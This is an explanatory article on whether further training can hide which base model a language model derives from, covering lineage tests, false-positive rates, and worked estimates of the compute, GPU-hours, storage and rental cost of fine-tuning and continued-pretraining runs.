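# Whether fine-tuning can erase a language model's provenance, and what it costs to try

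## What is a model's provenance, and what would count as erasing it?

A language model's provenance is its origin: the earlier model its developer started from, the models whose answers it was trained to imitate, and the text it was trained on. A language model is a program that writes by predicting text a fragment at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of making a leading one from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Many developers therefore take a model that somebody else has trained and train it further, and some do not disclose this. The evidence then has to come from the model itself, and enough further training might remove it.

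Written records often do not settle the matter. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, encourages developers to document what they upload. By the count in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), fewer than 30% of its models, then over 1.5 million, named the model they came from, and more than half had no documentation page at all. (Some of the rest, of course, had no parent to name.)

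Several parties want better evidence of a model's provenance. A developer who releases a model under a licence wants to know who has built on it and whether they keep to the terms. A company buying a model wants to know whether the model has inherited a weakness from an ancestor, such as a known way around its safeguards. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, envisage independent auditors tracking openly released models as they spread, because their use is hard to monitor. Developers accused of copying need evidence too. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, tested their method partly on whether it could clear models of false claims.

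### How a model gets its weights

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. A large model has billions of weights, mostly arranged in big tables (matrices), and anyone who has the weights file has the model. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next.

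Before training, developers set each of a model's weights to a random number, a step called random initialisation. Two developers who each do this get billions of numbers that have only their general spread in common, and this difference later makes it possible to detect whether one model descends from another. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, then adjusts the weights. The developer runs the network over a vast body of text, and after each batch an algorithm changes every weight slightly, in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

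A developer can also start from trained weights instead of random ones. The model that supplies the weights is the base model, the resulting model is a derived model, and descent through inherited weights is called weight lineage. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, similarly classifies a model as derived if it inherits another model's weights, but not if it reuses only the architecture or code.

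Most ways of making a derived model keep the base model's architecture and change its weights. In continued pretraining, the developer trains the model on a large new body of text or code, often hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Supervised fine-tuning uses a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the developer rewards or penalises them using a scoring rule or people's preferences. "Fine-tuning" can mean any further training of a base model or, more narrowly, training on examples or rewards to shape its behaviour.

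Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter takes less compute. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, about 16.8 million numbers, the developer trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and uses W + BA in place of W. B and A together have 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the number in W, and anyone who has them can subtract BA to recover the base model, apart from rounding error. Quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, is very common and involves no training. Of the eighteen direct offspring of one IBM model in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantised copies.

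Merging creates a model by averaging the weights of several others. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which sorts 143 relatives of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5-7B by how they were made, gives a fine-tuned model one parent and a merged model several. The question of which model a merged model comes from can therefore have more than one right answer. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues designed their method to return a set of likely ancestors. When two true ancestors were hidden among 50 candidates, the set included both in 96% of trials and contained 2.1 models on average.

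Two other methods change the model's layout. Pruning removes parts of a network, such as whole layers, and the developer then trains what remains. Meta made its small Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1, and Zhu and colleagues could match each layer of the small models to the layer it came from in the 8-billion-parameter original. Upcycling makes a model bigger by turning an ordinary "dense" model into a mixture of experts, a network in which each layer has several parallel blocks, the experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. The developer copies each layer's original block into all of that layer's experts, adds a new router and continues training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that the experts therefore begin as the same function, and only later training can make them differ.

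Upcycling also gives an early hint of how long reused weights remain an advantage. *OLMoE* (2024) turned a 1-billion-parameter model, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into one with eight experts and trained it on 610 billion more. The paper cites an earlier finding that an upcycled model keeps its lead over one trained from scratch until the further training reaches about 120% of the compute used to train the original dense model.

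### Inherited weights, imitation and shared data

Suppose a company trains a new model from random weights on millions of answers from a rival's chatbot. Does the new model come from the rival's model?

The new model does not descend from the rival's by weight lineage, because none of its weights derive from the rival's weights. Zhu and colleagues treat such a pair as independent. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) likewise counts two models as having the same origin only if they share a starting checkpoint, meaning a saved set of weights. By that rule, even Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B have different origins, though they come from the same developer and product line.

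The company's model derives from the rival's by imitation, because it was trained on the rival's outputs. This kind of training is called distillation, with the new model as the student and the rival's as the teacher. The terms of service of several AI providers forbid this use of their outputs. The student's training data includes the teacher's answers but need not include any of the text the teacher was trained on.

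Real models combine these relations. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has weights that descend from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1. It therefore has two origins, which require different tests. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the teacher by comparing grammatical habits, such as recurring sequences of nouns, verbs and prepositions, in the answers of twelve public models. Other groups had made these models by training DeepSeek's distilled models further. The method picked DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher in all twelve cases, although ten of the models had received no new R1 answers in the later training. This is good evidence about imitation, but the method doesn't identify whose weights the models contain.

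A model that imitates another can even pick up traits that suggest it inherited the other's weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small teacher models a preference for a particular animal, had them generate lists of numbers, and trained students on the numbers alone. When student and teacher were copies of one model, 97% of the students favoured the animal more than any comparison model did, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two had started from different random weights and seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points. A shared quirk therefore does not prove that weights were inherited, though a strong one makes it more likely.

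Shared training data can also make unrelated models look related. Most developers use much the same public text, and Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that independently trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a base model and its derivative. A shared training recipe can cause the same problem when comparing weights. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, measured how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer. Models of different sizes from the same series had similar profiles because their makers had used the same architecture and procedure, without copying any weights.

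### Two ways to be wrong

In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) define detection as deciding whether a suspect model derives from a given base model. The investigator looks either for a fingerprint, a feature that comes from a model's ordinary training and identifies its lineage, or for a planted mark, an identifying behaviour or signal that the owner trained in before release. Statisticians would start by assuming that the two models are unrelated (in the strictest version, that they had independent random initialisations) and ask whether the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption. The investigator can wrongly report an unrelated model as derived (a false positive) or miss a model that is derived (a false negative).

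Most tests produce a score for the pair. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the one observed if the two models were unrelated. A p-value of 0.01 means that one unrelated pair in a hundred would score that high by chance, not that the suspect has a 99% probability of being a copy. The difference matters a great deal when someone screens many models at once. If ten of 1,000 suspects derive from a given base, a test that flags every p-value below 0.05 and catches all ten will also flag about 50 of the 990 unrelated models, because its false-positive rate (the share of unrelated models it flags) is 5%. Five in six of the flagged models would then be unrelated to the base.

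Very small p-values keep false alarms rare even in a search through many models. Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained values of about one in 100 million or less for all but six of more than 40 derived models. At that threshold, a search through 1.5 million unrelated models would produce 0.015 false alarms on average. Many other methods give no p-value and instead classify two models as related if their similarity exceeds a cut-off. Qiu and colleagues object that nobody can then bound the rate of false claims.

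Raising the cut-off wrongly flags fewer unrelated models but misses more derived ones. An ROC curve plots the share of derived models that the test catches against the share of unrelated models that it wrongly flags, for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which tested language models of about 30 million parameters, comparing weights directly gave an AUC of 1.0. Comparing singular values, which summarise how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs, gave only 0.73.

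An AUC figure averages over all cut-offs, including lax ones that nobody would use to accuse a company, and a perfect score on a few dozen pairs cannot establish a false-positive rate of one in a million. The figure also depends on which pairs count as related. Models in the same series that were trained from separate random starts share no copied weights, so failing to link them is hardly a defect in a test for copying. Chen and colleagues do treat it as a defect, reporting that one established weight test did worse than chance at telling same-series pairs from pairs of independent origin.

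### What the investigator can see

An investigator with weight access can read the suspect model's weights, run the model and inspect its internal workings. With query access, the investigator can only send prompts and read the answers, as with a model on a company's website. Some services also return the probabilities of individual tokens, which are more informative than the text. Hu and colleagues call this grey-box access. The investigator has the least information when only text is available, such as posts from a social media account, and they can't choose the prompts and may not know them.

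Investigators with less access to a model generally get weaker evidence. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes tests on outputs as less reliable than tests on weights, because outputs are partly random and less stable. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches for cases where the investigator has only text. One was to look for overlaps between the text and the base model's training data, which required several hundred thousand tokens to give consistent results. The other needed only a few hundred tokens, but the investigator must first retrain several copies of part of the base model.

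The investigator's knowledge of the base model also matters. Both approaches require knowing the order in which the developer used the base model's training data, and few companies publish that order. The weight tests of Zhu and colleagues need only the two models' weights.

### Erasure relative to a test

Investigators may use different tests and have different access to a model, so one may be able to detect its origin when another can't. A workable definition of erasure is that a derived model's origin has been erased, for a given test and level of access, if the test can no longer distinguish the model from an unrelated one at a stated false-positive rate.

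Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on program code, shows why a definition of erasure has to specify both the test and the access it requires. When Zhu and colleagues compared the models' next-token probabilities, Code Llama was further from Llama 2 than two unrelated models were. That test misses Code Llama's origin, which Meta announced openly. Comparing the two models' weights detected the relation, with a p-value too small for a computer's standard number format to hold. Tests with the same access can also disagree. One of the paper's weight tests relies on the order of the network's internal units, and a reordering that leaves every output unchanged defeats it. Another test first matches the units in the two models and still detects the relation.

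Erasing a model's provenance also has to leave the model useful, otherwise overwriting the file with random numbers would count. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 29 derivatives of Pythia, a family of open research models, and only three had p-values above 1 in 100,000. Those three were much worse than their base models at predicting ordinary text, with an average error (the "loss") of 4.5 to 5.6 instead of about 3. Hu and colleagues tested roughly 700 fine-tuned or quantised models, and the ones their method missed tended to have lost much of their general ability.

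A negative result does not prove independence. When the method of Jang and colleagues identifies no teacher, they conclude only that the present evidence favours none of the candidates. The model may have had a teacher that was not on the list. A negative result also doesn't always mean that provenance was erased. Suppose an auditor runs a weight test on the model that the company trained from random weights on its rival's answers. The verdict "unrelated" is correct, because the model never inherited any weights. The rival's complaint is about imitation, and only a test for a teacher could support it.

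## How much compute, GPU time and storage does a large fine-tuning run take?

The main cost of trying to train away a model's origin depends on the size of the model and the amount of training text. Developers often publish both, so an outsider can usually estimate this cost.

The standard formula for the compute of a training run, in FLOP, is C = 6ND. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. N is the number of weights, or parameters, the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the run.

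The 6 is the number of operations per weight per token. In the forward pass, the network computes its prediction, which takes two operations per weight, one to multiply an input by the weight and one to add the result to a running total. In the backward pass, the training program works out how the weights should change, which takes four more. One multiplication and one addition find how much the weight contributed to the error, and another pair passes the error back to the previous layer. Updating the weight itself adds almost nothing, because it happens only once per batch and a batch usually contains millions of tokens.

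The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the earlier ones in the same passage, which takes more compute as passages get longer. For a model with 28 layers, each 3,584 numbers wide, attention adds about 11% to the total when passages are 8,192 tokens long and about 43% when they are 32,768. The formula also has a smaller error in the other direction, because N usually includes a table that the model uses only to look up tokens, without multiplying anything. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this table can be 7% of the weights. The two errors nearly cancel for short passages, but the formula underestimates the total for long ones.

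### A worked example

Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a programming model that Alibaba released in 2024, has the 28 layers just described and 7.6 billion parameters. Alibaba made it by continued pretraining of Qwen2.5, its general model of the same size. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) gives the amounts of text as 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5 and over 5.5 trillion more for the programming model. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) divides this further pretraining into a stage on single files and a stage on whole code repositories. The formula gives

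6 × (7.6 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Converting this to time requires the speed of the chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used graphics processor (GPU) for AI training, can do at most 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use. No training run reaches that speed, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the maximum that a run achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is a good result for an ordinary dense model. So:

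GPU-hours = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds)

At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 396 trillion FLOP per second, so the run takes about 176,000 H100-hours. That is about a week on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, or nearly four months on 64.

According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals from specialised cloud companies stood at $2.74 per H100-hour on 16 October 2026, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53. The run would cost about $480,000 at the first price and $620,000 at the second. Rental prices have been changing quickly. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 prices. In late November, Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rentals had become more expensive over the year even as AI companies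 charged less per token. But at about the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. A change of up to 40% from the October index, in either direction, would put the cost between $290,000 and $675,000.

At the same model size, speed and price, training the base model on 18 trillion tokens takes 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 576,000 H100-hours and about $1.6 million. The extra-training ratio, meaning the compute used for further training divided by the compute used for the base model, is 0.31. Because the two models are the same size, this is just 5.5 trillion tokens divided by 18 trillion. Few openly documented models have had so much further training relative to their base, which makes Qwen2.5-Coder a demanding case for any test of weight lineage.

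Both sums are far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as the cost of a leading model. A 7-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and GPU rental for one successful run is only part of what a developer spends.

### Memory and storage

During training, the GPUs have to hold much more than the weights. Most developers use some version of an algorithm called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. One averages the recent gradients (the direction and size of the correction calculated from each batch), and the other averages their squares, which the algorithm uses to set the step size. Mixed-precision training does most arithmetic on 16-bit numbers but also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. Each weight then needs 16 bytes: 2 for the 16-bit weight,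 2 for its gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 4 for each of the two averages.

For 7.6 billion parameters, the total is 122 gigabytes (GB), and an H100 has 80 GB of memory. A full fine-tune of even this small model therefore needs at least two H100s, and normally more, because the GPUs must also store intermediate results from the forward pass. Developers can reduce the total by storing the averages with fewer digits.

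A checkpoint from which training can resume takes less space than this. It keeps the precise weights and both averages, at 12 bytes per parameter, along with small items such as the current position in the training data. It can leave out the gradients, which the program will recompute, and the 16-bit weights, which are the precise ones rounded. For the 7.6-billion-parameter model, that comes to 91 GB. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 billion tokens and keeps them all, a run of 5.5 trillion tokens produces 55 checkpoints, which take up 5 terabytes (TB). The finished model, at 2 bytes per parameter, is 15 GB.

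The training text is larger. Programs store each token as its number in the model's vocabulary. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, but Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 152,000, so each token normally takes 4 bytes and 5.5 trillion tokens take 22 TB. The original text takes about as much space again, and any text the developer collected and then filtered out adds more. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, storing the tokens and all 55 checkpoints would cost under $700 a month. Fast storage attached directly to a GPU cluster costs several times more, but is still a minor expense for a model of this size.

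### Why trillion-parameter models are cheap to train but expensive to store

The largest open models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their experts for each token. The US company Cursor built its programming model Composer 2 on one of these, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

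Each token's computation uses only the active parameters, so N in the formula is 32 billion. But the next token may use different experts, so the GPUs have to hold all 1.04 trillion parameters. In a full fine-tune, they also have to hold a gradient, a higher-precision copy and two running averages for each parameter. The table compares what it would take to train Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and a model of Kimi K2.5's size on 5.5 trillion tokens each.

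| | 7.6 billion parameters, all active | 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| H100-hours at 40% utilisation | 176,000 | 742,000 |
| Rental at $2.74 an hour | $480,000 | $2.0 million |
| Weights alone | 15 GB | 2.1 TB |
| Training state in GPU memory | 122 GB | 16.6 TB |
| H100s needed just to hold that state | 2 | 208 |
| One resumable checkpoint | 91 GB | 12.5 TB |
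| Tokenised text | 22 TB | 22 TB |

The larger model needs about 4 times as much compute and 137 times as much storage for its weights and checkpoints. If it used all its parameters for every token, it would need another 33 times as much compute, or about 24 million H100-hours, which would cost about $66 million.

Keeping all 55 checkpoints of the larger model would take nearly 690 TB, or about $17,000 a month at the assumed price. Developers can avoid most of this storage by keeping the full training state for only the last few checkpoints. The 208 GPUs are harder to avoid, because a full fine-tune of the larger model requires a cluster. A developer willing to wait can train the small model on a single server with eight GPUs.

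40% utilisation is also optimistic for mixture-of-experts models. The Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company Upstage trained a model with 102 billion parameters, 12 billion active, on 480 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. After months of optimisation, the run processed 7,200 tokens per second. That figure must be per GPU, because the company planned for three months of training and any other reading implies more than a year. By the 6ND formula, each GPU performed 518 trillion FLOP per second, about 23% of a B200's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. At that utilisation, the larger model in the table would take about 1.3 million H100-hours and cost $3.5 million.

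### Adapters and supervised fine-tuning

Most fine-tuning uses far less text than Qwen2.5-Coder did. Suppose a developer has 100,000 prompts with good answers, averaging 1,000 tokens each, and trains the 7.6-billion-parameter model on them three times, for a total of 300 million tokens. A full supervised fine-tune, which changes every weight, takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or just under 10 H100-hours, and costs about $26.

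Training a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights frozen, saves only about a third of the compute. The program must still run the forward pass and pass the error back through every layer. It skips only the step that calculates a correction for each frozen weight, so it does about 4 operations per weight instead of 6. The example would take 6.4 hours instead of 9.6.

Training an adapter mainly saves memory. An adapter of rank 16 on each of the model's main matrices has about 40 million parameters in total, so its training state takes 0.65 GB instead of 122 GB. With the frozen weights, the total is about 16 GB plus intermediate results, which fits on one GPU. The saved adapter takes up roughly 80 MB.

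For a trillion-parameter model, memory matters even more. Training on the same 300 million tokens would take only about 40 H100-hours of computation, but a full fine-tune needs at least 208 H100s to hold the training state. With that many GPUs, the computation would take 12 minutes, probably less than the time needed to load the model. With an adapter, 26 GPUs can hold the frozen weights.

Real datasets for supervised fine-tuning are sometimes larger than the example, but still small compared with pretraining. To teach its model to use software tools, Upstage generated 161,608 practice examples containing about 1.3 billion tokens. One pass through them takes less than 0.01% of the compute the company used for pretraining.

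Continued pretraining takes several orders of magnitude more compute. Alibaba also made a mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math, by training Qwen2.5 on over 1 trillion tokens. For a model with 7.6 billion parameters, one pass through those tokens takes about 32,000 H100-hours and costs $88,000, with an extra-training ratio of 0.06. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, about 18,000 times as many as in the supervised example. A developer who spent $26 and one who spent half a million dollars can both truthfully say they fine-tuned a base model, so a claim that a fingerprint "survives fine-tuning" means little without a token count or an extra-training ratio.

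### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, so the run has to generate the training text as well as train on it. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2 operations per active weight, and training on it takes 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. It usually takes a much larger share of the GPU time, because the model generates each answer one token at a time and the GPU has to read all the active weights from memory for each token. For the 7.6-billion-parameter model, an H100 needs about 4.5 milliseconds to read the weights and could do the arithmetic 300 times faster. Generating hundreds of answers in parallel lets the GPU use each reading for many tokens, but each answer needs additional memory, and a few very long answers can hold up the rest. As an illustration, if the GPUs reach 10% utilisation during generation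 and 40% during training, generation takes 57% of their time. A FLOP count alone therefore understates the GPU time that reinforcement learning needs.

Training a model to act as a programming agent takes still more equipment, because every attempt needs a separate computer environment where the agent can open files, run commands and wait for test results.

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

*Composer 2 Technical Report* describes in unusual detail how Cursor turned someone else's very large model into its own product. Before training, Cursor compared the open models Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on their knowledge of programming, their ability to follow a file through a long series of edits, and how well they predicted the company's private code. It chose Kimi K2.5 because the model had strong results overall and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

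The team then continued pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code. It used most of the compute on passages of about 32,000 tokens, then trained more briefly on passages of up to 256,000 tokens, and finished with a short supervised fine-tune on programming tasks. This stage ran on Nvidia B300 GPUs in an 8-bit number format, which is faster but less precise than 16-bit.

The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on a large set of coding problems, in simulated sessions of Cursor's own software. They updated all of the model's parameters instead of training an adapter, and never trained on the same problem twice. Separate groups of machines handled training, answer generation, the coding environments and evaluations. The GPUs were in three regions, and the CPUs that ran the coding environments were in four. Each environment was a virtual machine with its own browser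 and desktop, and the software that managed them could handle hundreds of thousands in a single cluster. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the model to generate its answers, on clusters in the United States and Europe.

Those clusters needed the new weights after every training step. A full copy at 2 bytes per parameter is 2.1 TB, so Cursor sent only the compressed difference from the previous version. This came to a few gigabytes because a single step of reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, though many steps can add up to a substantial change.

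Cursor has not said how many tokens or GPU-hours the run used, so its compute can only be estimated per token. Each trillion tokens of continued pretraining on Kimi K2.5 takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 135,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, and the long passages add somewhat more. For the successor model, Composer 2.5, Cursor kept the same base model and recipe but used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

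### What developers have disclosed

Some developers have published enough to check the formula against real runs. In 2023, Meta gave a total for Code Llama in its paper, and the academic team behind Llemma, a mathematical model built on Code Llama, did the same for their model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3 in its 2024 technical report. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the number of tokens for an upcycled model, and the model card for Upstage's *Solar Open 2* (2026) gives both tokens and GPU time.

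| Run | Starting weights | Tokens | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B (2023) | Code Llama 7B | 200 billion | 8 × 10²¹ | 23,000 A100-hours |
| Code Llama, first nine models (2023) | Llama 2 | 500 billion or more each | about 2 × 10²³ | 400,000 A100-hours |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B (2024) | Qwen2-7B, upcycled | 4.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²³ | 265,000 H100-hours (estimate at 40%) |
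| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (2024) | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.5 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 176,000 H100-hours (estimate at 40%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | From scratch | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.79 million H800-hours |
| Solar Open (2026) | From scratch, by Upstage's account | 19.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 760,000 B200-hours (estimate from its speed) |
| Solar Open 2 (2026) | 2.3% of weights from Solar Open, the rest random | about 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2 million B200-hours |
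| Composer 2 (2026) | Kimi K2.5 | Undisclosed | Unknown | Undisclosed; B300s |

The amount of computation in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. In 16-bit arithmetic, the older A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100 and about 2,250 trillion for the B200. At equal utilisation, a B200 therefore does about as much computation in one hour as an A100 does in seven. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. It has the same 16-bit arithmetic speed but slower links between chips.

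The formula works well for DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters. At 40% utilisation, it gives 2.3 million GPU-hours for pretraining, and DeepSeek reported 2.66 million. The rest of DeepSeek's total GPU-hours went to training on longer passages and later fine-tuning. For Llemma 7B, the formula gives 18,000 A100-hours, and the actual run took 23,000.

The formula greatly underestimates the GPU time for Solar Open 2. For 15 billion active parameters and 12 trillion tokens, it predicts about 330,000 B200-hours at 40% utilisation, or 580,000 at the speed Upstage achieved with the first Solar Open. Upstage reports 2 million, so a plan based on the formula would have allowed for only between a sixth and a third of the GPU time. The model card gives one total, which may include experiments and reinforcement learning, and the new architecture may also have run less efficiently.

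The extra-training ratio varies widely among runs that began from an existing model. Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, and Meta added 500 billion to make Code Llama 7B, a ratio of 0.25. Alibaba built Qwen2-57B-A14B from Qwen2-7B, which had been trained on 7 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 4.5 trillion. That is only 64% as many tokens, but the new model uses about 14 billion parameters for each token, nearly twice as many as its base, so the further training took about 1.2 times the compute of the base model's pretraining. *OLMoE* cites an earlier finding that an upcycled model loses its lead over one trained from scratch at close to this ratio.

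Solar Open 2 fits neither category neatly. Upstage kept only the 2.3% of weights that still fitted after it redesigned the architecture, and set the rest at random. The company says this gave training a better starting point and sped up its early stages. A strict test for inherited weights should detect a relation between the two Solar models, even though nearly all of Solar Open 2's weights started out random and training it took about as much computation as training a model from scratch.

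### Costs that the formula omits

DeepSeek calculated a total of $5.6 million by pricing its GPU-hours at $2 each. Many news reports treated this as the cost of the model, but DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The 6ND formula also excludes them.

Individual experiments can take little compute. Upstage tested its design choices on small prototypes trained on 50 to 100 billion tokens, and the largest of these tests would have taken about 0.1% of the compute of the final run. Together, experiments can take a lot of compute because there are many of them, and some don't improve the model. While preparing Qwen2, Alibaba relaxed its quality filter and enlarged its dataset from 7 trillion tokens to 12 trillion, then found that the extra text brought no significant improvement. Cursor tested whether continued pretraining would help later reinforcement learning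 by trying its recipe on a smaller Qwen model at three levels of compute, then applying supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to each result.

Full-scale runs can fail too. At Cursor, a standard way of scaling 4-bit numbers made the reinforcement learning diverge, meaning the updates became unstable and stopped improving the model. A faster but less exact method of division also made it diverge, after about a hundred steps. Hardware fails as well, so Cursor kept spare machines running to let training continue. If 1,024 GPUs save a checkpoint every hour, a failure that stops all of them wastes about 500 GPU-hours on average, plus the time needed to restart. At Upstage, loading the training data at first took more than eight hours, so each start wasted 3,800 GPU-hours across 480 idle GPUs. The engineers cut the loading time to about eight minutes.

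They also raised the training speed from 4,000 to 7,200 tokens per second per GPU. At the original speed, pretraining would have taken 119 continuous days instead of 66 and used about 600,000 more B200-hours. A less experienced team training the same model on the same data could pay nearly twice as much for GPU time.

Training data can be expensive even when the text is free to download, because somebody has to collect, filter and deduplicate it, and there may not be enough. Upstage found too little good Korean text and used other models to generate 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data. If those models used 30 billion parameters per token (the true average may be quite different), generating the data would take 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is nearly a fifth of the compute for pretraining Solar Open, and more than the compute for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's further training. Because text generation runs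 at low GPU utilisation, its share of GPU time would be larger than its share of compute.

Staff also add to the cost. *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists 54 contributors. A smaller project could manage with far fewer, but ten engineers who each cost their employer $400,000 a year would still cost $2 million over six months, about four times the GPU rental for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

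## Why do traces of the starting weights survive further training?

Continued pretraining on trillions of tokens changes almost every weight in a model, but the result can still match its base model in ways that unrelated models don't. This is because random initialisation determines which of the network's internal units performs which function, and later training doesn't have to change that assignment.

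### An arbitrary order

Consider a network with one input, x, two hidden units and one output. Each unit multiplies x by its input weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's value by that unit's output weight and adds the two products. Suppose unit 1 has an input weight of 3 and an output weight of 2, while unit 2 has 1 and −4. When x is 2, the units' values are 6 and 2, and the output is

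(2 × 6) + (−4 × 2) = 4.

Swapping the two units gives unit 1 the weights 1 and −4 and unit 2 the weights 3 and 2. The network now adds the same two products in the opposite order, so its output is still 4. It also gives the same output as the original network on every other input, even though all four weights differ when compared position by position.

Mathematicians call this property permutation symmetry. A layer with n hidden units has n × (n − 1) × … × 1 equivalent orders. Each layer of Qwen2.5 7B has 18,944 hidden units, so the number of orders for one layer has about 72,800 digits. Other parts of a language model can be reordered too. For example, the numbers that each layer passes to the next can go in any order, as long as every layer uses the same order.

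Random initialisation gives a model one of these orders. Two developers who start from separate random weights have essentially no chance of getting the same one, so a match between two models' orders can give an exact p-value for shared origin.

Later training normally keeps the units in the order they started in. The update to each unit depends on what that unit already does, so if a developer swapped the two units before training, their updates would swap too, and training would produce the same network with its units swapped. No order is better than another, and moving between orders usually makes the network worse along the way. Halfway along the straight line between the two example networks, both units have an input weight of 2 and an output weight of −1, so for x = 2 the network outputs −8 instead of 4.

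### Do derived models stay in the same region?

Researchers apply the same midpoint test to real models. They mix two models' weights in varying proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. If the loss stays low for every mixture, the two models lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned from the same base usually stay in its low-loss basin, while models from separate random starts end up in disconnected regions. Differences in the order of units may account for much of that separation. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes a 2022 conjecture that independently trained networks would share roughly one basin if their units were first put into matching order. *Mode Connectivity Beyond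 Classifiers* (2026) reports that straight low-loss paths between models are common when the models shared the early part of their training or when their units have been matched.

Moderate further training seems to leave the connection intact. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) found no barrier between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In *PRISM* (2026), Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues continued pretraining IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 on about 27 billion tokens, then applied reinforcement learning. When they tested mixtures of weights along the path between the three versions, the share of maths problems solved rose from 17% to 76% and then to 80%, with no sharp drop along the way.

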